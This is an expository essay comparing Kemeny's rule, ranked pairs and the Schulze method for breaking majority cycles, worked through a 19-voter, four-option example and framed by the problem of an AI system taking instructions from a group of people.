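# Kemeny, Schulze and Ranked Pairs as Rules for Resolving Majority Cycles When an AI Serves a Group

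## Majority cycles and the problem they set for an AI that serves a group

Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method are voting rules that turn several people's rankings of the same options into a result for the group. They belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, and they address a problem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. When a group votes on three options two at a time, a majority may prefer the first to the second, another majority the second to the third, and yet another the third to the first. Each option then loses to another, so majority voting alone does not determine which is best.

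Developers of AI systems now face the same difficulty because they train those systems on the judgments of many people who disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on this. Usually, human annotators pick the better of two responses from a language model, and the developer then fits a single scoring function to all the picks. When the annotators hold different opinions, fitting the function combines their preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. The pooled comparisons can also form a cycle even when each annotator's own picks are consistent.

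### A group as the party an AI serves

Suppose that 19 people share an AI system and instruct it to do what they want as a group. The AI's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts, is then composite, and the AI treats the group's decision procedure as if it were one person giving instructions. Critch and Krueger present a similar idea in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI and human extinction. They describe alignment as behaving well according to the values of "a human, an institution, or humanity as a whole". Their "single human stakeholder" may be an institution if it can be modeled as a single human, but they leave open when such modeling is appropriate.

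Majority cycles are one reason why it is open. Theorists usually assume that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but nothing guarantees this of a group. "Do what the group wants" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a procedure for turning 19 opinions into one. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) model the deployed AI system itself as a social choice function, a mapping from people's preferences to an outcome, though they add that they are not reducing democratic government to adding up preferences. Whether an AI should obey a voting rule's output at all is a separate question, and answering it requires first understanding how the rule works.

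### Nineteen ballots and six majorities

A ballot is whatever a voter submits, which here is a ranking of all the options from best to worst, without ties. The profile is the full list of ballots. In the profile below, 19 voters rank four options, which might be policies, statements, or possible AI responses.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | A C B D |
| 3 | B C D A |
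| 2 | B D A C |
| 2 | B D C A |
| 3 | C D A B |
| 3 | D A B C |

No option has a majority of the 19 first places (B has seven, A six, and C and D three each), so we compare the options in pairs. Twelve ballots rank A somewhere above B (six ACBD, three CDAB and three DABC), and the other seven rank B above A. Counting the other five pairs the same way gives six results in all.

| Result | Ballots on the winning side | Tally | Margin |
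|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 6 ACBD, 3 CDAB, 3 DABC | 12–7 | 5 |
| B beats C | 3 BCDA, 2 BDAC, 2 BDCA, 3 DABC | 10–9 | 1 |
| C beats D | 6 ACBD, 3 BCDA, 3 CDAB | 12–7 | 5 |
| D beats A | 3 BCDA, 2 BDAC, 2 BDCA, 3 CDAB, 3 DABC | 13–6 | 7 |
| A beats C | 6 ACBD, 2 BDAC, 3 DABC | 11–8 | 3 |
| B beats D | 6 ACBD, 3 BCDA, 2 BDAC, 2 BDCA | 13–6 | 7 |

The margin of X over Y is how many more voters rank X above Y than rank Y above X. A margin graph has an arrow from X to Y, labeled with the margin, wherever a majority prefers X to Y. This graph has six arrows. The arrows from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A form a majority cycle, a loop in which a majority prefers each option to the next. The graph also contains two shorter cycles, A to B to D to A and A to C to D to A. All three cycles include the arrow from D to A.

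An option that beats every other option head to head is a Condorcet winner. Adding just two voters can leave a profile without one, as in an example from Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues' *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (2016). They simplified it from one that Condorcet gave in 1788. Eleven voters choose among Peter, Paul and James, and Peter beats each of the others 6–5. Then two more voters join, who rank James first, Peter second and Paul last. Peter now beats Paul 8–5, Paul beats James 9–4, and James beats Peter 7–6. The 19-voter example also has no Condorcet winner, because A loses to D, B loses to A, C loses to both A and B, and D loses to both B and C.

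When there is no Condorcet winner, the Smith set identifies the options still in contention. It is the smallest group of options each of which beats every option outside the group, so it must include anything that beats one of its members. If it contains A, it must also contain D, which beats A, then C, which beats D, and then B, which beats C. The same reasoning applies from any other starting option, so the Smith set here contains all four options and rules none out. If the voters had also ranked a fifth option that all of them put last, the Smith set would exclude it, but the cycle among the other four would remain.

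### Why a cycle is not a tie

A majority of the group prefers one option to the other in every pair, but these preferences conflict. With 19 voters who rank everything strictly, no head-to-head vote can be tied, and two of the six results are as lopsided as 13–6. This differs from a four-way tie, which a coin toss could settle because the group has expressed no preference between the options.

The problem does not depend on the one close result. If a single BCDA voter swapped B and C, C would beat B 10–9, but both of the shorter loops would remain. No change to any one ballot could produce an unbeaten option, because every option loses at least one pairwise vote by three or more, and one ballot can shift a margin by only two.

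The cycle does practical harm when the group decides by a series of votes in which the winner of each vote meets the next option. If the options come in the order A, B, C, D, then A beats B and C but loses to D, so D wins. The order A, B, D, C makes C the winner, the order A, D, C, B makes B the winner, and the order D, C, B, A makes A the winner. Whoever sets the order can therefore produce any of the four results. An AI that consulted its users on two options at a time would be setting that order, perhaps without anyone noticing. The economist Kenneth Arrow later gave this as a reason for wanting a group's preferences to form a proper ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, a ranking makes the choice independent of the path that leads to it.

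Any ranking of the four options has to overrule at least one majority, since no ranking can agree with every majority in a cycle. The ranking ABCD overrules only the majority for D over A, but that is one of the two largest majorities in the profile. The ranking BCDA overrules two smaller majorities, A over B and A over C. Deciding whether it is worse to overrule one majority of 13 voters or two majorities of 12 and 11 takes a principle beyond the ballot counts, and rules for breaking cycles differ mainly in the principle they apply.

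Such a rule is a completion rule, which picks the Condorcet winner when there is one and has its own way of deciding when there is none. CIVS, an online voting service, uses the term, offers five such rules and shows the result under each. It advises people running an election to commit to one rule beforehand, to avoid arguments later. That seems right, especially where an AI acts on the result. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) applied three well-known voting methods to one profile of 23 voters and three options, and got three rankings, each with a different option on top. With ballots like those, anyone who chooses the method after seeing them can decide which option wins.

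Some proposals for AI leave out this step. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) defines a "Condorcet AI" as a powerful AI that acts on what billions of people would want and always selects the Condorcet winner if one exists. Cederborg objects to what such an AI would do to minorities. The definition also does not constrain the AI's choice among A, B, C and D in a profile like the 19-voter one, which has no Condorcet winner.

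### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered procedures that turn a profile into a group ranking and set conditions on them, which textbooks now state as five. The procedure must accept every possible profile (unrestricted domain). Its result must always be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering). If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranking must put X above Y (weak Pareto). The group ranking must not always follow the same voter's strict preferences (nondictatorship). The group's order of X and Y must depend only on how the voters order X and Y (independence of irrelevant alternatives). With three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

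Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. A completion rule that returns a ranking restores the ordering but must give up independence, as the 19-voter example shows. If every voter moves B and C to the bottom of the ballot and keeps D and A in the same order, D still beats A 13–6 and now beats B and C unanimously, so D is the Condorcet winner and any completion rule puts it first. A rule that satisfied independence would then also have to put D above A in the original profile, because each voter orders D and A the same way in both profiles. The same argument would require the rule to put A above B and B above D, and no ranking can meet all three requirements.

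The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers giving up conditions other than independence. Unrestricted domain can be dropped when the voters' preferences are known to have a convenient shape, for instance when everyone judges the options by their place on one line and likes them less the further they lie from a favorite point. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always yields a ranking. But a designer who has to choose the rule before seeing any ballots can seldom count on preferences having that shape. One can also weaken social ordering so that only strict preferences have to be consistent, but Allan Gibbard showed that the procedures this admits are oligarchies in which each member holds a veto. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that anyone who works from rankings and wants neither dictators nor vetoers should weaken independence.

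Independence of irrelevant alternatives is also the condition with the weakest defense. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected that "irrelevant" is a misleading word for what it excludes. In the American presidential election of 2000, the condition would forbid the group's ranking of Gore and Bush to depend on what voters thought of Nader, even though he was on the ballot and relevant to the choice. But without the condition, voters can gain by misreporting their opinion of a third option, and adding or removing an option can change the order of two others. Completion rules differ in how much they allow these problems.

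### A winner or a full ranking

It also matters whether the AI needs only a winner from the vote or some ranking of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a voting method broadly enough that it may return a single option, a set of tied options or an ordering of all the options. An AI that has to give one response needs only a winner. It needs more if its first choice may prove impossible and it must know what to try next, or if a developer wants to grade every response in a set. With four options, there are four possible winners and 24 possible rankings without ties. Asking only for a winner does not avoid Arrow's result, since Conitzer and colleagues point to a similar theorem for procedures that return just one option.

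Choosing a winner can be much easier than producing a full ranking. If every voter in the 19-voter example ranked a new option E first, E would be the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Smith set, so an AI that needs a single option could act at once. An AI that needs the full ranking would still have to resolve the cycle among A, B, C and D. Cycles below the winner do not affect who wins, which is partly why CIVS tells its users that the completion rule usually makes no difference to who comes first.

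A consensus ranking is the single ranking that a rule returns for the whole group, and its top option is the winner. A rule that only picks a winner can also produce a ranking if one removes the winner, applies the rule again to the remaining options, and repeats until every option is ranked. CIVS does this with a rule based on runoffs. Whether a cycle remains after the first removal depends on which of the four options was removed. Removing A leaves no cycle, since B beats C and D, and C beats D, but removing B leaves a cycle in which A beats C, C beats D, and D beats A.

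## Kemeny's rule: the ranking with the fewest disagreements

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed settling conflicts between majorities by counting individual voters' disagreements. His rule chooses as the consensus the ranking that contradicts the ballots the fewest times, with every voter and every pair of options counting equally. Kemeny had in mind a group of experts who had each ranked the same things.

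### Measuring the distance between rankings

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options whose order differs between them. ABCD and ACBD are at distance 1, since they differ only on B and C. ABCD and BCDA are at distance 3, because A is above B, C and D in the first and below them in the second. The distance also equals the smallest number of swaps between neighboring options that turns one ranking into the other. With four options, it ranges from 0 to 6.

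Kemeny's rule adds up the distances from a proposed ranking to all the ballots and returns the ranking with the smallest total, or several rankings if they tie. In the 19-voter example, ABCD is at distance 1 from the six ACBD ballots, 3 from the three BCDA ballots, 3 from the two BDAC ballots, 4 from the two BDCA ballots, 4 from the three CDAB ballots and 3 from the three DABC ballots, for a total of 6 + 9 + 6 + 8 + 12 + 9 = 50. No other ranking has a total this low, so ABCD is the Kemeny ranking, even though no voter submitted it, and A is the winner.

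Kemeny justified the distance with a set of geometric axioms but left open how to use it. Young and Levenglick (1977) recount in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that he borrowed two candidates from statistics. The median ranking minimizes the sum of the distances to the voters' rankings, and the mean ranking minimizes the sum of their squares. Suppose three voters submit ABC and two submit BCA. ABC has a total distance of 4 against 5 for BAC, so the median is ABC. Squaring gives large distances more weight, and ABC then scores 8 against 5 for BAC, so the mean is BAC, even though A is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of three of the five voters. Young and Levenglick prefer the median because it always puts a Condorcet winner first and the mean may not. "Kemeny's rule" now refers to the median.

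### The price of reversing a majority

One can also compute a ranking's total from the margin graph, without going back to the ballots. Take any pair of options. If the ranking follows the majority on that pair, it disagrees with the voters in the minority. If it goes against the majority, it disagrees with the voters in the majority, who outnumber the minority by exactly the margin. Adding up over all pairs gives an identity:

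*total disagreements = (sum of all the minorities) + (sum of the margins of the reversed arrows)*

The sum of the minorities is the same for every ranking. Minimizing disagreements therefore means reversing the set of arrows with the smallest total margin that leaves no cycle. Peters (2026) uses this equivalence in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* to connect the rule to the feedback arc set problem, a standard graph problem that is hard to solve when there are many options.

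In the 19-voter example, each ballot orders six pairs, so there are 114 pairwise votes. The minorities on the six pairs are 7, 9, 7, 6, 8 and 6, so any ranking must contradict at least 43 of those votes. The table lists some of the 24 possible rankings, with the number of disagreements each adds by reversing majority arrows.

| Ranking | Majorities reversed | Cost | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
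| ABCD | D over A | 7 | 50 |
| ACBD | D over A, B over C | 8 | 51 |
| BCDA | A over B, A over C | 8 | 51 |
| CBDA | A over B, A over C, B over C | 9 | 52 |
| BDAC | A over B, C over D | 10 | 53 |
| CDAB | A over C, B over C, B over D | 11 | 54 |
| DABC | B over D, C over D | 12 | 55 |
| DCBA | all except D over A | 21 | 64 |

We can show that 7 is the minimum without checking all 24 rankings. All the cycles share the arrow from D to A, so reversing that one arrow is enough, for a total of 7. A ranking that keeps D over A must break the cycle A to B to D to A by reversing A over B (5) or B over D (7), and the cycle A to C to D to A by reversing A over C (3) or C over D (5). The smallest total is then 8, from reversing A over B and A over C, which gives BCDA.

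Kemeny's rule therefore chooses between ABCD and BCDA by adding up the margins of the majorities each ranking overrules. It picks ABCD, despite the large majority for D over A, because BCDA's total is one vote higher. Such a narrow result is fragile. If one DABC voter swapped A and B, the margin of A over B would fall from 5 to 3, BCDA's total would fall to 6, and B would win.

Kemeny's rule counts each contradicted vote the same, however strongly the voter feels about it. A voter who submits ACBD puts A three places above D and one place above C, but a consensus ranking that reverses either pair adds one disagreement. For this reason, Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, describes Kemeny's rule as a natural extension of majority rule, which also ignores intensity of preference. Borda's rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda presented in 1770, uses positions on the ballot. With four options,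 each voter gives 3 points to the first option, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. In the 19-voter example, B gets 30 points, A and C get 29 each, and D gets 26, so Borda's rule elects B, while Kemeny's rule elects A. Positions are an imperfect guide to intensity, because a voter may be nearly indifferent between first and last, and adding options to the ballot can change the positions of the others.

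### The most likely ranking

Condorcet had another reason for counting votes on pairs. He regarded voters as judges who try to determine which option is really better and sometimes make mistakes. If a correct ranking exists, the ballots are evidence about it, and we can look for the ranking that makes those ballots most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate.

Suppose each voter orders each pair correctly with probability *p*, where *p* is greater than one half, and all these judgments are independent. If ABCD is the correct ranking, then 64 of the 114 pairwise votes are right and 50 are wrong, and the probability of getting exactly these votes is *p*⁶⁴(1 − *p*)⁵⁰. If BCDA is correct, 63 votes are right and 51 are wrong, and the probability is *p*⁶³(1 − *p*)⁵¹. Each further disagreement replaces a factor of *p* with the smaller factor 1 − *p*, so the ranking with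 the fewest disagreements has the highest likelihood for any *p* above one half.

Accounts differ slightly on how much of this Condorcet worked out. Young, in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), credits Condorcet with a new and statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking, now called Kemeny's rule. According to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* (2004), Condorcet's own procedure for breaking cycles gives consistent results only for three options, and Young correctly applied the likelihood principle to the general case.

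The derivation assumes that a correct ranking exists, which is doubtful when ballots express what people want rather than what they believe. It also makes several other assumptions, including that a voter's judgments on different pairs are independent. This cannot literally be true of ranked ballots. With four options, a voter judges six pairs, and independent judgments can come out in 64 ways. Only 24 of those are rankings, and the rest contain cycles. We can fix this by supposing that voters whose judgments form a cycle start again until they reach a ranking. This divides the likelihoods of all 24 candidate rankings by the same number, so the Kemeny ranking still has the highest likelihood.

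The other assumptions matter more. The derivation gives every voter the same *p*. If we knew that one voter was right 90% of the time and another 60%, the likelihood calculation would weight the first voter's disagreements about 5.4 times as heavily as the second's. The derivation also uses the same *p* for every pair, although people probably confuse two options of similar merit more often than the best with the worst. Finally, it assumes that voters err independently. If six voters submit ACBD because they all read the same misleading article, their ballots contain much less evidence than six separate judgments would, but Kemeny's rule still gives each ballot full weight.

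Even when all the assumptions hold, the most likely ranking can have a low probability of being correct. In the 19-voter example, ABCD is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as BCDA, or only 1.5 times as likely when *p* is 0.6. At that value of *p*, if all 24 rankings were equally probable before the vote, ABCD has about a 23% chance of being exactly right.

The most likely ranking also doesn't have to begin with the option most likely to be best, which Brandt and colleagues call surprising. The probability that A is best is the sum of the probabilities of all six rankings that begin with A, and the most likely ranking, ABCD, is only one of them. When *p* is 0.6, this sum is about 43% for A, 29% for B, 21% for C and 6% for D, so A is also the option most likely to be best. When *p* is 0.52, ABCD is still the most likely ranking, but B is slightly more likely than A to be the best option (27.6%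 against 26.7%). The two are equally likely to be best when *p* is about 0.534.

This is because when voters do little better than chance, one more disagreement hardly lowers a ranking's probability. All six rankings that begin with a given option then count almost equally, so the option most likely to be best is the one whose rankings have the fewest disagreements on average. The six that begin with B average 12.5 disagreements, against 13.5 for A, 13.5 for C and 16.5 for D. This average depends only on how many pairwise votes the option wins against the others, which is also its Borda score. With fairly unreliable voters, someone who wants only the best option and accepts Condorcet's model should therefore use Borda's rule, as Young also recognized. The statistical argument supports using Kemeny's rule to estimate a ranking, but it supports choosing the top option in that ranking as the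 winner only when *p* is high enough.

One can also interpret the rule without assuming that a correct ranking exists. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young contrasts the eighteenth-century view of voting as a search for the correct ranking with the view that voters have different values and the aim is a fair compromise. Young argues that both views lead to the same method under suitable conditions. On the second view, *p* has no meaning, and the case for the rule has to rest on the properties we would want in a compromise.

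### Young and Levenglick's theorem

In a 1978 journal article, Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only rule with three such properties. They considered rules that take any profile from any number of voters and return one ranking, or several if there is a tie.

*Neutrality* means that the rule treats all options alike. If every voter swapped A and B on their ballot, A and B would swap places in the result and nothing else would change. A rule that favored the status quo would not be neutral.

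*Reinforcement*, which Young and Levenglick call consistency, concerns two separate groups of voters. If a rule returns the same ranking for both groups, it must also return that ranking for their pooled ballots. If there are ties, it must return exactly the rankings it returned for both groups. Kemeny's rule satisfies this because the number of disagreements with the pooled ballots is the sum of the numbers for each group. A ranking with the fewest disagreements in each group therefore has the fewest in total, and any ranking that does worse in either group has more in total.

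Under the *Condorcet condition*, if a majority prefers X to Y, no consensus ranking may place Y immediately above X. If X and Y tie and are neighbors in a winning ranking, swapping them must give another winning ranking. The condition is stricter than the usual requirement to put a Condorcet winner first, and it implies that requirement because a Condorcet winner ranked any lower would have an option it beats immediately above it. The condition covers only neighbors because they can be swapped without affecting any other pair, so overruling the majority between them can't improve agreement on any other pair. When other options stand between X and Y, a swap changes more than one comparison. In the 19-voter example, ABCD overrules the majority for D over A but still satisfies the condition, because A and D are not neighbors and each option beats the one just below it.

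The Condorcet condition rules out 19 of the 24 rankings in the example, leaving ABCD, BCDA, BDAC, CDAB and DABC. Each of the four alternatives comes first in at least one of these. Neutrality does not narrow the list further. Reinforcement excludes every ranking but Kemeny's, because it constrains how the rule behaves across all profiles at once.

The proof first shows that only the margins matter. If two profiles A and B have the same margins, there is a third profile C that leaves every pair tied when added to either one. By the Condorcet condition, a profile in which every pair is tied returns all possible rankings. When all three profiles are pooled, B and C cancel, so reinforcement requires the same result as for A alone. A and C also cancel, so the result must be the same as for B alone. A and B therefore have the same result. Since margins don't depend on who cast which ballot, neither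 does the rule, and Young and Levenglick did not have to assume equal treatment of voters separately.

The rest of the proof is geometric and treats each set of margins as a point in space. Reinforcement implies that the points where the rule returns a given ranking form a convex region, meaning the line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Young and Levenglick show that the boundaries between these regions must lie exactly where two rankings have the same number of disagreements.

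Young and Levenglick also prove a stronger result, which replaces the unusually worded Condorcet condition with a much weaker one. The weaker condition applies only to an option that ties with every other option, and requires that such an option can stand anywhere in a winning ranking. Only three rules satisfy this condition together with neutrality and reinforcement. One always returns every ranking, another returns the Kemeny ranking upside down, and the third is Kemeny's rule. Requiring that a group with a single member gets that member's own ranking excludes the first two. The result therefore depends mainly on reinforcement, which weakens any suspicion that the Condorcet condition was chosen to produce Kemeny's rule.

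Lederer reaches Kemeny's rule another way, starting from a wide class of rules, including Borda's, in which a voter's support for X over Y may depend on where the two stand on the ballot. Kemeny's rule is the only one in this class whose ranking of the available options never depends on how voters rank unavailable ones. This condition is much weaker than Arrow's independence condition, because the order of X and Y may still change when the set of available options changes.

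### Why the theorem is about rankings

No completion rule can guarantee that two groups that each elect A will also elect A together, although reinforcement makes as much sense for winners as for rankings. Suppose nine new voters form a second group alongside the original 19, with five submitting ADBC and four DABC. In the new group, A beats D 5–4 and beats B and C unanimously, so every completion rule elects A. Kemeny's rule also elects A in the original group. When we pool the 28 ballots, D beats A 17–11, B 15–13 and C 16–12. D is now the Condorcet winner, so Kemeny's rule must elect D instead of A.

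Young and Levenglick show that any completion rule can violate reinforcement in the same way. Suppose the rule elects X from a profile with no Condorcet winner, so some option Y beats X. Now suppose a large group of voters joins, all of whom rank X and Y in the top two places, and X leads Y among them by exactly the margin by which Y led before. X is the Condorcet winner of the new group. In the pooled profile, X and Y tie and both beat everything else, so the rule has to return both. Reinforcement would require it to return X alone, because both groups elect X. The only neutral rules that treat all voters alike and satisfy reinforcement for winners are those that award points by position, like Borda's, possibly with further sets of points to break ties. These rules do not always elect the Condorcet winner.

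Kemeny's rule avoids the contradiction because reinforcement for rankings applies only when two groups agree on the whole order. The rule gives ABCD for the original 19 voters and ADBC for the nine new ones. Since these rankings differ, the condition does not restrict the pooled result, which is DABC.

The theorem supports the rule only to the extent that one cares about reinforcement. Young and Levenglick doubted that a ranking rule without it could win general acceptance. Brandt and colleagues report that few people object to completion rules for violating reinforcement when choosing winners, and that some regard reinforcement as a mathematical principle with less moral force than other principles. They also report two arguments for it. It extends to whole groups the idea that unanimous agreement should prevail, and without it an organizer can change the outcome by splitting or merging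 the electorate. The second argument applies to an AI that consults its users in two separate panels and acts only on the winner. Under Kemeny's rule, both panels could choose A when all the users together would have chosen D, and the AI would discover this only if it pooled the ballots.

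## Ranked pairs and the Schulze method: keeping the stronger majorities

In 1785 Condorcet proposed that a group facing a majority cycle should discard its weakest majority. With three options, Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all do this and give the same result. With four or more options, Condorcet's instructions are unclear, and the three rules can each elect a different option.

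### Condorcet's rule for three options

Condorcet's first example of a cycle has 60 voters. The figures in the passage, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection* (2020), imply that 23 voters rank the options ABC, 17 rank them BCA, two BAC, ten CAB and eight CBA. B beats C 42–18, C beats A 35–25, and A beats B 33–27. The majority for A over B is the weakest. Without it, B is above C and C is above A, so the ranking is BCA and B wins, although A has the most first places.

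All three rules reach this result. Kemeny's rule breaks a cycle of three by reversing a single arrow, the one with the smallest margin. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from the largest down, so it accepts the first two and rejects the third. The Schulze method compares the routes from one option to another through the margin graph. For each pair of options in a three-way cycle, the route in one direction includes the weakest majority and the route in the other direction avoids it, so the second route is stronger. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, show that several other modern rules pick the same winners as Condorcet's rule when there are three options.

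### Why his text leaves four options unclear

Condorcet described the general procedure twice, in different words. In the main part of his essay, he says to delete the majorities with the least support, one after another, until the rest no longer contradict each other. In the preface, he says to start from the largest majority and work down, stopping as soon as the majorities taken so far give a result. Barnett notes that Condorcet never worked through an example of the deletion step. The historian Isaac Todhunter complained that the "obscurity and self-contradiction are without any parallel" in his experience of mathematical works.

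The 19-voter example shows how much the two versions can differ. Its margins are 7 for B over D and for D over A, 5 for A over B and for C over D, 3 for A over C, and 1 for B over C. If we delete the weakest majorities first, B over C goes first and A over C second, but A, B and D still form a cycle. Deleting A over B breaks it. The three remaining majorities put B and C above D, and D above A, but they don't order B and C, because we deleted B over C before knowing whether we needed to.

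Starting with the largest majority, we accept B over D and D over A, then reach A over B, which contradicts them. Condorcet does not explain what to do with a large majority that conflicts with still larger ones. If we skip A over B and continue, B wins. Young's reading of the same passages leads to Kemeny's rule, which elects A. We therefore can't determine from Condorcet's text which modern rule follows his method.

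### Ranked pairs

The economist Nicolaus Tideman supplied the missing instruction, which is to skip any majority that conflicts with those already accepted. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) was written to address a different problem, vote splitting. Tideman admits at the start of the paper to having used the tactic at age 12, when running for class treasurer against Michelle. Tideman nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, to split Michelle's vote, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Tideman wanted a rule that would prevent this tactic from working and still elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

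Ranked pairs works in three steps:

1. List the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list and lock in each majority, unless it would close a cycle with those already locked. If it would, reject it.
3. Read the ranking off the locked majorities.

In the 19-voter example, the steps go as follows.

| Majority | Margin | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over D | 7 | lock | nothing to conflict with |
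| D over A | 7 | lock | the order so far is B, D, A |
| A over B | 5 | reject | B is already above A, through D |
| C over D | 5 | lock | C is now above D and A |
| A over C | 3 | reject | C is already above A, through D |
| B over C | 1 | lock | nothing yet orders B and C |

The ranking is BCDA, and B wins. The procedure orders every pair of options between which there is a majority, because it either locks that majority or rejects it when a chain of locked majorities already orders the pair the other way.

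Small majorities matter under ranked pairs when the larger ones don't settle the order of two options. Here, the majority for B over C is the smallest of the six, but it decides the winner. If one BCDA voter swapped B and C, that majority would reverse, the procedure would lock C over B at the last step, and C would win.

One can also check a finished ranking without repeating the procedure. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, call a ranking a "stack" if, whenever it places X above Y even though Y beats X, a chain of options leads down the ranking from X to Y. Each option in the chain must beat the next by at least the margin by which Y beats X. They prove that the stacks are exactly the rankings that ranked pairs can produce.

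BCDA passes this test. It overrules two majorities, A over B with a margin of 5 and A over C with a margin of 3. The chain from B to D to A has a margin of 7 at both steps, and the chain from C to D to A has margins of 5 and 7. Kemeny's ranking, ABCD, fails because it overrules the majority for D over A, which has a margin of 7, and every chain down the ranking from A to D includes a step with a margin of 5 or less.

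### The Schulze method

In 1997, Markus Schulze proposed another way to use chains. Members of an election-methods mailing list discussed it over the following year, and an academic journal published it in 2011. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) presents it as a small change to minimax, an older rule that elects the option whose worst defeat is the mildest. In the 19-voter example, A and D each lose by 7 in their worst defeats, B by 5 and C by 3, so minimax elects C.

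CIVS uses a version of minimax by default, on the grounds that the minimax winner is the option that could become the Condorcet winner with the fewest extra ballots. C would need four new voters who rank it first, B would need six, and A and D would need eight each. But minimax can elect an option from outside the Smith set, and it can pick the same winner after every voter reverses their ranking. Schulze's change removes these defects, and in random simulations the two rules agreed in almost 99% of cases.

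The Schulze method compares chains of majorities. A chain from X to Y is a path along arrows in the margin graph, and its strength is the smallest margin on that path. X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

For example, the direct arrow from B to C is a chain of strength 1. The longer chain from B to D to A to C has margins of 7, 7 and 3, so its strength is 3, and no other chain from B to C is stronger. From C to B, the chain through D and A has margins of 5, 7 and 5, so its strength is 5. Doing the same for every pair gives the full table.

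| Strongest chain from | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 7 | – | 3 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | – | 5 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 3 | – |

C's chains to each of the others have a strength of 5, and their chains to C have a strength of only 3, so C ranks first. B ranks above D and A, and D ranks above A, each by 7 to 5. The ranking is therefore CBDA, although a majority of the voters prefer B to C.

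Comparing chains in this way can never produce a new cycle. Suppose X ranked above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, and the strongest chain from X to Y was the weakest of the three winning chains. Joining the chain from Y to Z to the chain from Z to X would then give a chain from Y to X at least as strong as the one from X to Y, so X could not rank above Y. The same argument works for longer cycles.

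### Three rules and three winners

| Rule | Ranking | Winner | Margins it overrules | Disagreements with the ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | ABCD | A | 7 | 50 |
| Ranked pairs | BCDA | B | 5, 3 | 51 |
| Schulze | CBDA | C | 5, 3, 1 | 52 |

Kemeny's rule preserves as many of the individual voters' judgments on pairs as possible. Ranked pairs preserves the largest majorities, even if that means overriding several smaller ones. The Schulze method ranks option A above option B when the strongest chain of majorities from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A, even if a direct majority prefers B.

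The first two of these aims are related. Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-orderings*, describe a family of rules that includes one for each. Each rule in the family scores a ranking by raising every margin it overrules to a power *p* and adding up the results, then chooses the ranking with the smallest total. When *p* is 1, this is Kemeny's rule. As *p* grows, large margins count for more, until a single one outweighs all the smaller ones put together. From that point on, the result is the ranked pairs ranking. As *p* approaches zero, the sizes of the margins stop mattering, and the rule overrules as few majorities as possible.

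In the 19-voter example, ABCD has a penalty of 7*ᵖ* and BCDA has a penalty of 5*ᵖ* + 3*ᵖ*. With *p* = 1, the penalties are 7 and 8, so A wins. With *p* = 2, they are 49 and 34, so B wins. The winner changes when *p* is about 1.26. Aazami and Bray assume that no two margins are equal. Some margins are equal here, but the calculation still leads to the ranked pairs result.

They also prove that raising the margins to a power *p* is the only continuous way of scoring them that meets a few mild requirements. Multiplying the electorate by ten must not change the result, a larger margin must not count for less than a smaller one, and only the size of a margin may matter. These requirements do not determine *p*. Someone who prefers Kemeny's rule to ranked pairs, or the reverse, needs a view about how much worse it is to overrule one large majority than two moderate ones, and the ballots contain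 no information about that.

No value of *p* gives the Schulze ranking, CBDA. This ranking overrules every majority that BCDA overrules, as well as the majority for B over C, so it always has a higher penalty. It also violates Young and Levenglick's Condorcet condition, because it places C immediately above B although a majority prefers B to C.

Another weakness of the chain that puts C above B is that it relies on the majority for A over B as its last link, yet the Schulze ranking overrules that majority by putting B above A. Zavist and Tideman's test rules this out because the chains it uses may only move down the ranking.

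Given these objections, I don't think CBDA is a good consensus ranking of the 19 voters' opinions. The objections matter less if the group only needs a winner, because nobody then has to defend the order of the other three options. C's worst defeat is also by only three votes, which counts in its favor.

Sometimes two of the three rules agree. In the first worked example in Schulze's paper, which has 21 voters and four options, the Schulze method elects an option that ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule both place third. That option's worst defeat, by three votes, is smaller than any other option's, as C's is here.

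### Equal margins

The 19-voter example has two majorities with a margin of 7 and two with a margin of 5. The order in which we take tied majorities doesn't affect the ranked pairs result here, but it can after a small change to the ballots. If one BDAC voter swaps B and D, the margin of B over D falls to 5, level with A over B and C over D. D over A is still the largest majority, so we lock it first. We can then lock either A over B or B over D, but not both. If we take A over B first, the ranking is CDAB and C wins, but if we take B over D first, it is BCDA and B wins.

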